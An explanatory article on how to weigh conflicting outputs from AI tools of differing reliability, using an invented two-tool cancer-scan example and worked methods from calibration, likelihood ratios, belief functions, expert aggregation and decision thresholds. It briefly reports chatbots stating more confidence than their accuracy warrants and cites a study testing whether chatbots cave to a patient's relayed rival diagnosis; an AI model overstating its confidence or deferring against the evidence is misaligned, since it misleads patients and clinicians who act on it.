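# Choosing between conflicting AI outputs of differing reliability

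## When two AI answers conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer many questions that people act on, and two systems can answer the same question differently. In medicine, some software estimates from a scan whether a growth is cancerous, and chatbots advise on symptoms and treatment. In the June 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% of US adults reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. When two outputs conflict, the more confident one may have less evidence to support it, so anyone who has to act needs a way to weigh them.

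In an invented example, two AI tools analyse the same scan, which shows a suspicious growth. Tool A puts the probability that the growth is malignant at 95%, a figure it has given in only 20 cases where a biopsy or later follow-up settled the diagnosis. Tool B puts the probability at 30%, a figure it has given in 2,000 such cases from similar hospitals. Real products also estimate the risk of malignancy. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed lung products with the CE mark required for sale in the European Union and checked them for six tasks, including this one.

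The case of the doctor with both figures on her screen raises three questions: how much each output should count, what she would need to know to work that out, and what people actually do when a confident output conflicts with a better-tested one. What people do may differ from what they should do, because the screen may not show the information needed to weigh the outputs well, and people may ignore that information when it is there.

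### What a confidence figure means

Stated confidence is how sure a system or a person claims to be of a particular answer, either as a number ("95%") or in words ("almost certainly"). Tool B's 30% for "malignant" is also 70% for "benign", so Tool B is favouring "benign" rather than merely hesitating. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence in this sense from uncertainty, the spread of a model's predictions over all the possible answers. Suppose a chatbot gives pneumonia a 40% chance. Its stated confidence in pneumonia is the same however the other 60% is distributed, but pneumonia is second best if all of that 60% is on heart failure and the clear favourite if it is spread over six conditions at 10% each.

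Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often its answers at that confidence are right. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a model puts a group of patients at 10% risk, about one in ten should have the disease or later develop it. If Tool B is well calibrated at 30%, about 600 of the 2,000 checked cases it rated at 30% turned out malignant. If only 200 did, a doctor who sees "30%" should read it as nearer 10%.

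Calibration is a property of groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the estimated risk matches the observed rate for every possible combination of patient characteristics, but they call it utopian. So a calibrated 30% does not mean that this patient has a 30% chance of cancer given all her characteristics. Tools A and B could therefore both be perfectly calibrated and still disagree about her, because the patients Tool A scores at 95% and the patients Tool B scores at 30% are different groups, and she belongs to both.

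Checking calibration takes many cases. The same paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without for a precise curve of observed rates against estimated risks. Tool A's 20 cases cover only one point on such a curve, and a different outcome in one case would change the observed rate there by five percentage points.

Discrimination is how well a confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones. For a tool that estimates disease risk, it is how consistently patients with the disease get higher figures than patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

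A tool can be perfectly calibrated without being able to discriminate between cases at all. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Similarly, in a clinic where 30 in every 100 patients sent for a scan have a malignant growth, a program that prints "30%" on every scan without processing the image is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another. Tool B's 2,000 cases can establish that 30% is an accurate figure, but not, on their own, that the tool has detected anything in this scan. Testing that would require checking whether patients to whom it gives other figures have different outcomes.

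A model can also rank cases well but give probabilities that are too high. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives an example with two answers, a wrong one at 0.9 confidence and a right one at 0.99. The right answer ranks higher, but both figures are far too high for a model that is right half the time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two British models of ten-year heart disease risk in 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham ranked patients almost equally well (AUROC 0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for intervention, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

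Poor calibration is easier to live with than poor discrimination, provided that someone has kept records, because the doctor can use the observed rate in place of the printed figure. Records don't help if the figure is the same for everyone. Even with middling discrimination, filtering out wrong answers can lose many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

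Users often lack the figures they would need for any of this. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that studies of machine-learning prediction models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. Chatbots' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of the six models was no useful guide to whether their answers were correct on the task tested.

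### Support for the tool and support for the answer

Tools A and B also differ in how much testing they have had, which neither percentage shows. "Support for the tool" means how much testing a system has had and how similar the test cases were to the case at hand. "Support for the answer" means the findings, sources or reasons relevant to this particular answer.

The similarity of the cases is easy to underrate, but "from similar hospitals" counts for as much in Tool B's record as the number 2,000. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that good results in one place and period never establish how well a model will work elsewhere. In one study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart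 surgery, kept its discrimination in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, but its calibration drifted badly. It predicted 5.6% mortality at the start of that period, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% at the end, when 2.8% died. A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78, which fell to 0.52 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics and other factors, such as the make of the scanner. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from information other than the fracture.

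The kind of test matters as well. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) sorted the published evidence on 173 commercial products by level. The lowest levels cover technical and diagnostic accuracy, the next cover effects on doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, and the highest covers effects on society and costs. A tool with many accuracy studies may have none at the higher levels.

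An AI answer can be supported by tests of the tool or by evidence for the answer itself, and either can be strong while the other is weak. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a trial that tested one breast-screening product on nearly 55,000 women in Sweden. That is a great deal of support for the tool, but a score from such a product may come with no source or argument. A chatbot that nobody has tested on the question at hand might cite a large, well-run clinical trial. If a doctor looks up the trial and finds that it exists and that its patients resemble hers, she has good evidence for the answer, whatever the chatbot's record.

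An AI answer can name a sound source and still misapply it, so the reader has to check the working. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, asked the model Claude Opus 4.8 to rate the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, for 384 simulated patients. The revised Geneva score is a validated rule that adds up points for eight findings. When asked separately how many points each finding carries, the model gave the published values every time. Of its responses to the patient profiles that showed reasoning, 91% named a Geneva score. But among those that also stated a total and did not bring in a rival rule, the total was correct in only 104 of 197 under one wording of the patient's findings, and in 89 of 97 under another. A reader could have caught the wrong totals by adding up the points.

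### Where the conflicts arise

Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2026), in *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs*, tested how well two commercial tools, BoneView and RBfracture, detected fluid in the joint on 123 knee X-rays, using radiologists' readings as the standard. The published counts imply that the tools gave opposite answers on 30 images. RBfracture alone reported fluid on 29 of these and was right on 24. BoneView alone reported fluid on the other one and was right. BoneView raised no false alarms, which supports its positive answers, but its answer was negative in almost every conflict, and its negative answers were right only 57% of the time. Evidence that a tool is reliable therefore has to apply to the kind of answer in dispute. Huhtanen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the products' different thresholds for reporting fluid, so the conflict did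 not reflect two independent bodies of evidence.

Not all products diverge this much. In *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms*, the algorithms agreed well and did not often differ by more than one category. Some developers deliberately check for disagreement. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a monitor that runs five extra models on each scan, where low agreement with the main tool is a reason for more scrutiny.

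In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 patient questions about breathing problems. Physicians judged the answer clinically acceptable for 132 questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 122 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 111 with Grok 4.1. So on at least 21 questions, a patient who consulted both ChatGPT and Grok would have received one acceptable answer and one unacceptable one, with no label showing which was which.

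The same chatbot can also disagree with itself. Xiao and colleagues asked every question again some days later in a new conversation, and the two answers would have led to the same action in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT, 89.3% for Gemini and 84.7% for Grok. Outright contradictions were rare, with one pair for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found high consistency when researchers put 15 questions about bird flu to each model 30 times. However, it measured how similar whole texts were in meaning, and two similar texts may still differ on whether to go to hospital. Consistency is also weak evidence of reliability, because both answers can be equally unsafe, and Xiao and colleagues counted such pairs as consistent.

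A chatbot can also conflict with an established risk score. In Heston and Hwang's study, Claude and the revised Geneva score rated the same simulated patients. Their risk categories matched for 41.7% of profiles when the prompt listed both present and absent findings, and for 62.6% when it listed only present ones. Because the patients were simulated, nobody can tell from the disagreement alone which rating was closer to the truth. But some of Claude's ratings can't be justified under any weighting of the findings, because adding a risk factor lowered the category in 2% to 3% of the relevant comparisons.

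People also relay one AI system's answer to another. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether chatbots still evaluate the evidence independently when a simulated patient reports a different diagnosis from another AI, paraphrases its reasoning, and then argues that the odd one out is probably wrong.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997. Both terms describe behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish them from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a doctor may distrust a tool but follow it anyway because she has nothing better.

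Researchers define overreliance differently. Under the broad definition, it occurs whenever the user ends up with the AI's wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts only cases where the user starts out right and switches to the AI's wrong answer. Suppose the AI is wrong in ten cases. A doctor starts with the right answer in six and switches to the AI's answer in three of them. In the other four, she starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it. She over-relied in seven of ten cases under the broad definition and in three of six under the strict one. The strict count isolates the harm done by the advice because it excludes errors she would have made alone.

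If one tool's answer is a flat "malignant" and the other's is "benign", a doctor who sides with the wrong one over-relies on it and under-relies on the other. Probabilities are harder to score. If Tool B gives a growth a 30% chance of being malignant and it proves malignant, that doesn't make the estimate wrong, since about three in ten such growths should be malignant. A doctor can weigh two outputs well and still reach a conclusion that proves wrong, so counting overreliance case by case can mistake bad luck for bad judgement.

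## How much each answer should count, and when to act

How well a doctor weighed two AI outputs must be judged by what she could have known beforehand, not by how one growth turned out. Probability theory provides a standard for this. It treats an AI output like a symptom or a blood test result, as an observation that is more common in some patients than in others.

### Turning a stated figure into a frequency

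When Tool A prints "95%", the doctor learns only that it printed that figure. If 60% of the growths given that figure have proved malignant, "95%" is just a label for that group, and "group K" would be equally informative. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a decision maker who knows little about a question and asks an expert for a probability. It suggests that nobody can usefully define calibration apart from the decision maker, because what matters is how the expert's figure should change her own probability.

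The first step is to replace each printed figure with an observed rate. Suppose Tool A gave 95% to 20 growths, of which 12 were malignant, and Tool B gave 30% to 2,000 growths, of which 600 were malignant. The raw rates are 60% and 30%. But raw rates are unreliable when the record is short. If the record held only one case and it was malignant, the raw rate would be 100%. The usual remedy is to start with a prior, meaning how likely each possible rate seems before anyone looks at the record, and then use the record to revise it. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary malignant case and one imaginary benign case. Tool A's rate becomes 13/22, or 59%, and Tool B's becomes 601/2,002, which is still 30%.

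Twenty cases are too few to estimate Tool A's rate precisely, but they are enough to discredit the 95% figure. If 95% were right, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer malignant growths in 20 would be about three in a million.

### Odds, base rates and likelihood ratios

Averaging the two rates wastes evidence. If half of all such growths are malignant and two independent, well-calibrated tools each give a 70% chance of malignancy, the combined probability is 84%, because two separate observations point the same way.

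The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the growth is malignant divided by the probability that it is benign. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 95% is odds of 19 (95/5), and 30% is odds of 0.43 (30/70). The doctor starts from the base rate, the share of comparable patients whose growths are malignant. Here it is 50%, so her starting odds are 1. She then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each tool's output, which is how often that output occurs when the condition is present divided by how often it occurs when the condition is absent. An output three times as common in malignant growths as in benign ones triples the odds, and an output equally common in both leaves them unchanged.

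final odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of A's output × likelihood ratio of B's output

A tool's likelihood ratio, calculated from its record, is the odds of malignancy among the cases that received the figure divided by the odds of malignancy in the whole test sample. This example assumes that half the growths in each test sample were malignant, so the divisor is 1 and the likelihood ratio equals the odds at that figure. It also assumes that the tools' errors are independent, meaning that once it is known whether a growth is malignant, one tool's output does not help predict the other's.

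If we take the tools' outputs at face value, the final odds of malignancy are 1 × 19 × 0.43, or 8.1, which is a probability of 89%. With the observed rates, Tool A's likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 13/9, or 1.44. The final odds are then 0.62, a probability of 38%, so the growth is probably benign, even though the tools' outputs haven't changed.

Tool A's record is both bad and short, and each fault lowers the combined figure. If 19 of its 20 cases had been malignant, matching its stated 95%, the uniform prior would still have lowered that 95% to 91% and the combined figure to 81%. The further drop to 38% is due to the seven extra growths that proved benign.

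| Evidence on Tool A's "95%" | Rate used for Tool A | Combined with Tool B's 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (printed figure at face value) | 95% | 89% |
| 19 of 20 malignant | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 20 malignant | 59% | 38% |
| 12 of 20 malignant, low end of the plausible range | 38% | 21% |
| 12 of 20 malignant, high end of the plausible range | 78% | 60% |

The last two rows show how much uncertainty 20 cases leave. Given the uniform prior and 12 malignant growths in 20, there is a 95% chance that Tool A's true rate is between about 38% and 78%. If a doctor learned the true rate, the combined figure might be anywhere from about 21% to 60%. Tool B's 95% range is much narrower, at 28% to 32%, and would move the combined figure only between about 36% and 40%.

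This calculation uses two base rates, and both are easy to get wrong. The first is the base rate for the patient. If she came from a clinic where only one such growth in ten is malignant, the same two outputs would give about 6% instead of 38%. The second is the base rate in the sample on which the developer tested the tool. If only 20% of the growths in Tool B's test sample were malignant, a group with a 30% rate would contain more cancer than the sample as a whole. Tool B's "30%" would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.7, making it evidence for malignancy. If 30% of the test sample were malignant, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the output would carry no information, like the output of the program that prints "30%" on every scan. A doctor who knows a tool's calibration but not how much of its test sample was malignant can't tell whether its answer is evidence for or against malignancy.

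### Weight of evidence

Probability measures how strongly the evidence points one way, while weight measures how much relevant evidence there is. The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated this distinction in 1921 with two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions, with nothing to favour either colour. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but more evidence supports that figure for the first. New relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. Keynes called this "weight of argument", a term Peden (2018) prefers because lawyers use "weight of evidence" for the balance of evidence about guilt.

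*How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), by the philosopher James Joyce, explains that if beliefs are probabilities, the balance of the evidence shows in the probability itself, and its weight shows in how stable that probability is when new data arrive. If the next ten growths to which Tool A gives 95% all prove malignant, its rate rises from 59% to 72%. The same run of ten among growths to which Tool B gives 30% would raise its rate only from 30.0% to 30.4%.

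Keynes was unsure whether weight had much practical significance, and for a single choice that the doctor has to make now, his doubt is partly right. Suppose a million checked cases had shown that exactly 59% of growths to which Tool A gives 95% are malignant. She would combine 59% with 30% and get 38%, the same answer that 20 cases and a uniform prior give her. She should act the same way in both situations, because the plausible range around the 59% makes no further difference to the odds. She has already paid the price of thin evidence in the move from the tool's record towards the prior. To mark Tool A down again for having few cases would count the same fault twice. (People more often err in the other direction and give weight too little attention.)

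When a tool's record is short, the result depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior is a modest choice, but a doctor might have reason to trust the developer, such as its other products having performed as advertised. If her trust is worth 20 imaginary cases, 19 of them malignant, Tool A's rate becomes 31/40, or 78%, and the combined figure becomes 60%. The same imaginary cases would move Tool B's rate only from 30% to 31%. Two reasonable doctors can therefore look at the same 20 cases and disagree about whether the growth is more likely malignant or benign, and both can be consistent with probability theory. More data would bring them closer together. Weight therefore also matters when deciding whether to learn more, since there is more to gain from new data when the record is thin.

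### Belief functions and imprecise probability

Some theorists think that a single probability is the wrong way to represent thin evidence. In ordinary probability, if the doctor lowers her probability that a tumor is malignant, she must raise her probability that it is benign by the same amount. But the unreliability of a report of cancer isn't evidence that the tumor is benign. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, let her leave part of her belief uncommitted. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, compares this to a contingency reserve in a budget, which is money set aside without deciding how to divide it.

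To see how it works, suppose the doctor commits 0.3 of her belief to "malignant" because of Tool A and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. Because of Tool B, she commits 0.6 to "benign" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies the parts together:

- "malignant" gets 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12
- "benign" gets 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42
- 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, remains uncommitted
- 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, falls on the impossible combination of malignant and benign, and measures the conflict

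The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add to 1. The result is 15% support for malignant, 51% for benign and 34% uncommitted. With only a single probability, she would not see that about a third of her belief is not yet committed to either diagnosis.

The standard objection to Dempster's rule is that it discards the conflict between reports. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors assessing the same patient. One thinks meningitis is 99% likely, the other thinks concussion is 99% likely, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. Defenders can answer that the inputs are at fault, since each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. They can add that multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same absurd result. If each report leaves 10% of belief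 uncommitted, the support for a tumour drops to 1%, and meningitis and concussion get 47% each. Some people also react to conflict differently from the rule. When Curley gave people evidence implicating different suspects in a hypothetical crime, most continued to support the suspects implicated, but an identifiable minority withdrew support and became less decisive.

Another weakness, which is harder to repair, is that Dempster's rule assumes that the sources have independent information, as *Combining Bodies of Dependent Information* (Hummel and Manevitz, 1987) points out. Belief functions therefore need the same assumption as multiplying likelihood ratios. They also offer no obvious way to get the starting numbers from a tool's record.

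Another alternative, imprecise probability, represents belief by a set of probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. A doctor who refuses to choose among the plausible rates for Tool A would say only that the probability of malignancy is between 21% and 60%.

One argument for imprecision comes from a choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. If people instead give blue a range of probabilities, from zero to two thirds,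 both preferences can be reasonable, since each favours the bet with known chances. Critics reply that people may suspect the bet is rigged.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against the idea by considering how someone who followed it would bet. He imagines two bets, offered one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. But suppose someone's probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. The first bet is favourable if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%, and the range extends past both points. The natural rule is that each bet is optional, which permits this person to refuse both and miss out on a certain $5. A stricter rule, such as betting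 by the midpoint of the range, avoids this. But then the person bets exactly like someone with a precise probability of 45%, so the range seems to serve no purpose.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Even so, Elga's argument exposes a practical problem. If the doctor's rule is to operate above 50%, she can't tell from a range of 21% to 60% whether to operate today.

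*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out an objection by Roger White and Aron Vallinder that imprecise probabilities can also keep people from learning. If the doctor's committee includes every possible prior, some members are so sure that Tool A's 95% always means cancer that 12 cases in 20, or any other finite record, hardly moves them. Others are as sure of the reverse, so her range stays near 0% to 100% however much evidence she gets. She can avoid this by excluding the extreme priors, but she needs a reason to exclude them, and her evidence doesn't supply one. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise probabilities doesn't have this problem.

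Oddly, evidence can also widen the range of probabilities. A doctor who starts at a precise 50% and then reads the output of a tool she knows nothing about may end up with a range from 0% to 100%, which leaves her worse off than if she had never looked. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so they aren't a problem only for imprecise probability.

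In the two-tool case, ordinary probability always gives a figure to act on, and reporting the 38% with its range of 21% to 60% conveys most of the information that the rival methods are meant to preserve. But the figure can look more reliable than the prior it is based on.

### Tools that share their errors

All the calculations so far treat Tools A and B as independent sources of evidence. Suppose a third tool also gives 95%, but is Tool A under another brand name. Multiplying in its likelihood ratio would raise the combined probability from 89% to over 99%, even though the copy adds no evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about experts who merely repeat each other. Few tools are exact copies, but tools trained on the same scans, or on labels by the same radiologists, are likely to share some mistakes.

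Decision theorists studied this problem with human experts long before it arose with AI tools. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, Morris (1974) developed what he presents as the first theory for resolving differences between experts that is fully consistent with the Bayesian view, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. The follow-up, *Combining Expert Judgments*, proves a simple rule for using a single calibrated expert's estimate of a quantity, which is to multiply the expert's probabilities by your own and rescale the results to add up to 1. It gives a similar multiplication rule for several experts.

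But the doctor and the expert may already share information. Suppose both know that 20% of such growths are malignant, and a calibrated tool that takes this into account gives 30%. If the base rate is all the doctor knows, she should adopt the 30%. Multiplying it by her own 20% and rescaling would give 10%, because the base rate would count twice. According to *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, the essential shortcoming of Morris's rule is that it gives the decision maker no way to express how far her assessment and the expert's depend on each other. To calibrate the expert properly, she has to do the difficult work that the rule was meant to spare her. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers experts who share information with each other. If two tools have each learned from 100 cases and 80 of those are the same, they have 120 cases between them, not 200.

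Robert Winkler's model, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, explicitly allows for dependence between the sources' errors, and its results are quite sensitive to how strong that dependence is. For example, two tools measure a growth, one at 20 mm with a typical error of 2 mm, the other at 26 mm with a typical error of 4 mm. If their errors are independent, the best estimate gives 80% of the weight to the more accurate tool and comes to 21.2 mm. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the less accurate tool gets no weight and the estimate is 20 mm. At a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is 18 mm, lower than either measurement, because the tools then usually err in the same direction, with the less accurate one erring further. Its higher reading is therefore a sign that both are too high.

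Adding more tools of the same kind also helps less than it seems to. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on that number tends to be remarkably low. In the simplest case, where all the sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, *k* sources are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten tools are equivalent to 1.8 independent tools, and no number of tools is equivalent to more than two.

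Shared errors make agreement between tools less reassuring, but they strengthen the case for the better tool when the tools disagree. Take two tools that answer a yes-or-no question with accuracies of 90% and 80%. If their errors are independent, only the better tool is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and only the worse tool is right in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the better tool is right in 18/26 of those, or 69%. This is well below its overall accuracy of 90% because disagreements exclude the easy cases, where both tools are right. Now suppose the tools share errors, so that both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%. They then disagree in only 14% of cases, and the better tool is right in 86% of those.

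The right figure for settling a conflict between two tools is how often each has been correct when they disagreed, rather than its overall accuracy. Anyone who has run both on the same checked cases can count this directly. On the knee X-rays that Huhtanen and colleagues tested, RBfracture was correct more often than BoneView when the two disagreed.

### Scoring sources on their record

Roger Cooke's classical model avoids most assumptions about how experts think by testing them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works. Each expert answers the questions of real interest and also a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. An expert whose ranges are honest should miss about one time in ten. Three misses in ten could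 be bad luck, since an accurate expert would do that badly 7% of the time, but five misses would happen to an accurate expert only 0.2% of the time. That probability becomes the expert's score for statistical accuracy. (The published method also counts how the true values fall on either side of the median.)

The model multiplies this accuracy score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges, and weights the experts by the product. Informativeness typically varies between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores vary by several orders of magnitude, so a confident but unreliable source can't make up for poor accuracy by sounding precise. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

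In one application, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two of them received any weight. The combination of those two scored 0.928 for accuracy, against 0.044 for a combination that counted all nine equally, and its ranges were narrower. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because analysts used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to score the result. But performance weighting also beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies when tested on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

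Only 87 of the 322 experts in those 33 studies had accuracy scores above 0.05, and reputation was a poor way to find them. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other tracked experience and publications but not performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found, in a larger set of 530 experts, that combining experts' full ranges with performance weights improved point predictions by 65% over combining their medians. Most of the gain came from using the ranges, which gave a 46% improvement even with equal weights.

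The classical model deals with quantities, so it doesn't apply directly to Tools A and B, but the same reasoning does. Tool A's 20 checked cases serve as its calibration questions, and it does badly on them. A strict cut-off would give it no weight and leave the doctor with Tool B's 30%. Growths that Tool A rates "95%" are still malignant slightly more often than average, so the likelihood-ratio method keeps Tool A and gives 38%. The cut-off is safer when nobody knows how far the tools share errors, but it discards some information if the tools don't share errors.

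### Decision thresholds

To decide whether to act, the doctor compares the probability of disease with a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. If treating a patient who has the disease does an amount of good *B*, and treating one who doesn't have it does an amount of harm *H*, the threshold is *H*/(*H* + *B*). The threshold is 10% when *B* is nine times *H*, and 50% when they are equal. Patients may value the outcomes differently, so two patients with the same scan can have different thresholds.

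Suppose first that the hospital never operates without a biopsy, so the doctor only has to decide whether to do one, and that the threshold for doing one is 10%. Tool A's 95%, Tool B's 30%, the corrected 38%, and the whole range from 21% to 60% are all above it. The tools' estimates for the growth differ sharply, but they all support a biopsy, so the doctor can order one without deciding which tool to trust.

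If the growth is somewhere a needle can't safely reach, she has to choose between surgery and leaving it alone, with a threshold of 50%. The tools' results support opposite actions, so she has to weigh them. Taken at face value, they combine to 89%, which favours surgery, but with the observed rates they combine to 38%, which favours leaving the growth alone. A patient could have an unnecessary operation, or miss a necessary one, depending on whether her doctor had seen Tool A's record.

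The corrected answer is less secure here than for the biopsy because the range of 21% to 60% includes the threshold. The doctor who trusted the developer would get 60% and operate. When reasonable priors lead to different actions, it makes sense to ask whether she can find out more before she acts.

### Another test, a delay or a reversible step

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors a principle for when to gather more evidence before acting. Keynes had thought there was no evident principle for how much to gather. The model sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's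 reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

To put numbers on this, let surgery be worth 100 points if the growth is malignant and cost 100 points if it is benign. A further scan detects 90% of malignant growths, correctly clears 90% of benign ones, and costs 5 points in risk and inconvenience. Its errors are independent of those of both tools. If the probability of malignancy is *p*, then:

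- operating at once is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*)
- scanning first, and operating only if the result is positive, is worth 90*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 5
- leaving the growth alone is worth 0

The doctor should do nothing if *p* is below 15%, scan if it is between 15% and 85%, and operate at once if it is higher. At the face-value figure of 89%, she would skip the scan and operate. At the corrected 38%, or anywhere in the range from 21% to 60%, she should scan. A positive result would raise 38% to 85% and a negative one would lower it to 6%, so whether she operates would depend on the result.

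A test that can't change the decision isn't worth doing. Suppose the only available scan were right 60% of the time for both kinds of growth. A positive result would raise 38% to 48%, still below the threshold for surgery. The MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* uses this idea to define the testing threshold as the lowest probability at which a positive result would put the patient over the treatment threshold. For the better scan that would be 10%, and allowing 5 points for the scan's drawbacks raises it to 15%. The same reasoning applies to a third AI tool. If it shares most of its errors with Tool A or Tool B, its likelihood ratio will be close to 1 once the doctor knows their outputs, so it will seldom change the decision.

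Calculations like this one can make tests look less useful than they are. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the usual threshold model treats a test as either positive or negative, with fixed error rates, whereas many tests give a graded result. With a graded result, a doctor can choose the cutoff for a positive according to how likely the disease was before the test. The usual model ignores this option, so it undervalues the test and leads to too little testing. The same applies to any AI tool that outputs a percentage, because reducing "95%" and "30%" to "malignant" and "benign" discards information.

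Waiting can provide more information, as a test does, but the delay harms patients who are ill. Suppose that waiting three months for a repeat scan, again right 90% of the time, reduces the value of surgery on a malignant growth from 100 points to 90. If the chance of malignancy is 38%, waiting is worth about 25 points, while leaving the growth alone for good is worth 0 and operating now loses 24. If the chance is 89%, waiting is worth about 71 points and operating now is worth 78. So the doctor who took the tools at face value would be right, by her own figures, not to wait. If the growth might spread quickly, delay does more harm and the case for waiting weakens.

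A reversible step lowers the threshold because it limits the harm if the patient does not have the disease. Suppose a drug can control a malignant growth, and the doctor can stop the drug after a month. It does 40 points of good if the growth is malignant and 10 points of harm if it is benign, so its threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Tool A's figure, Tool B's figure and the full corrected range are all above 20%, so the doctor can again act without settling the conflict.

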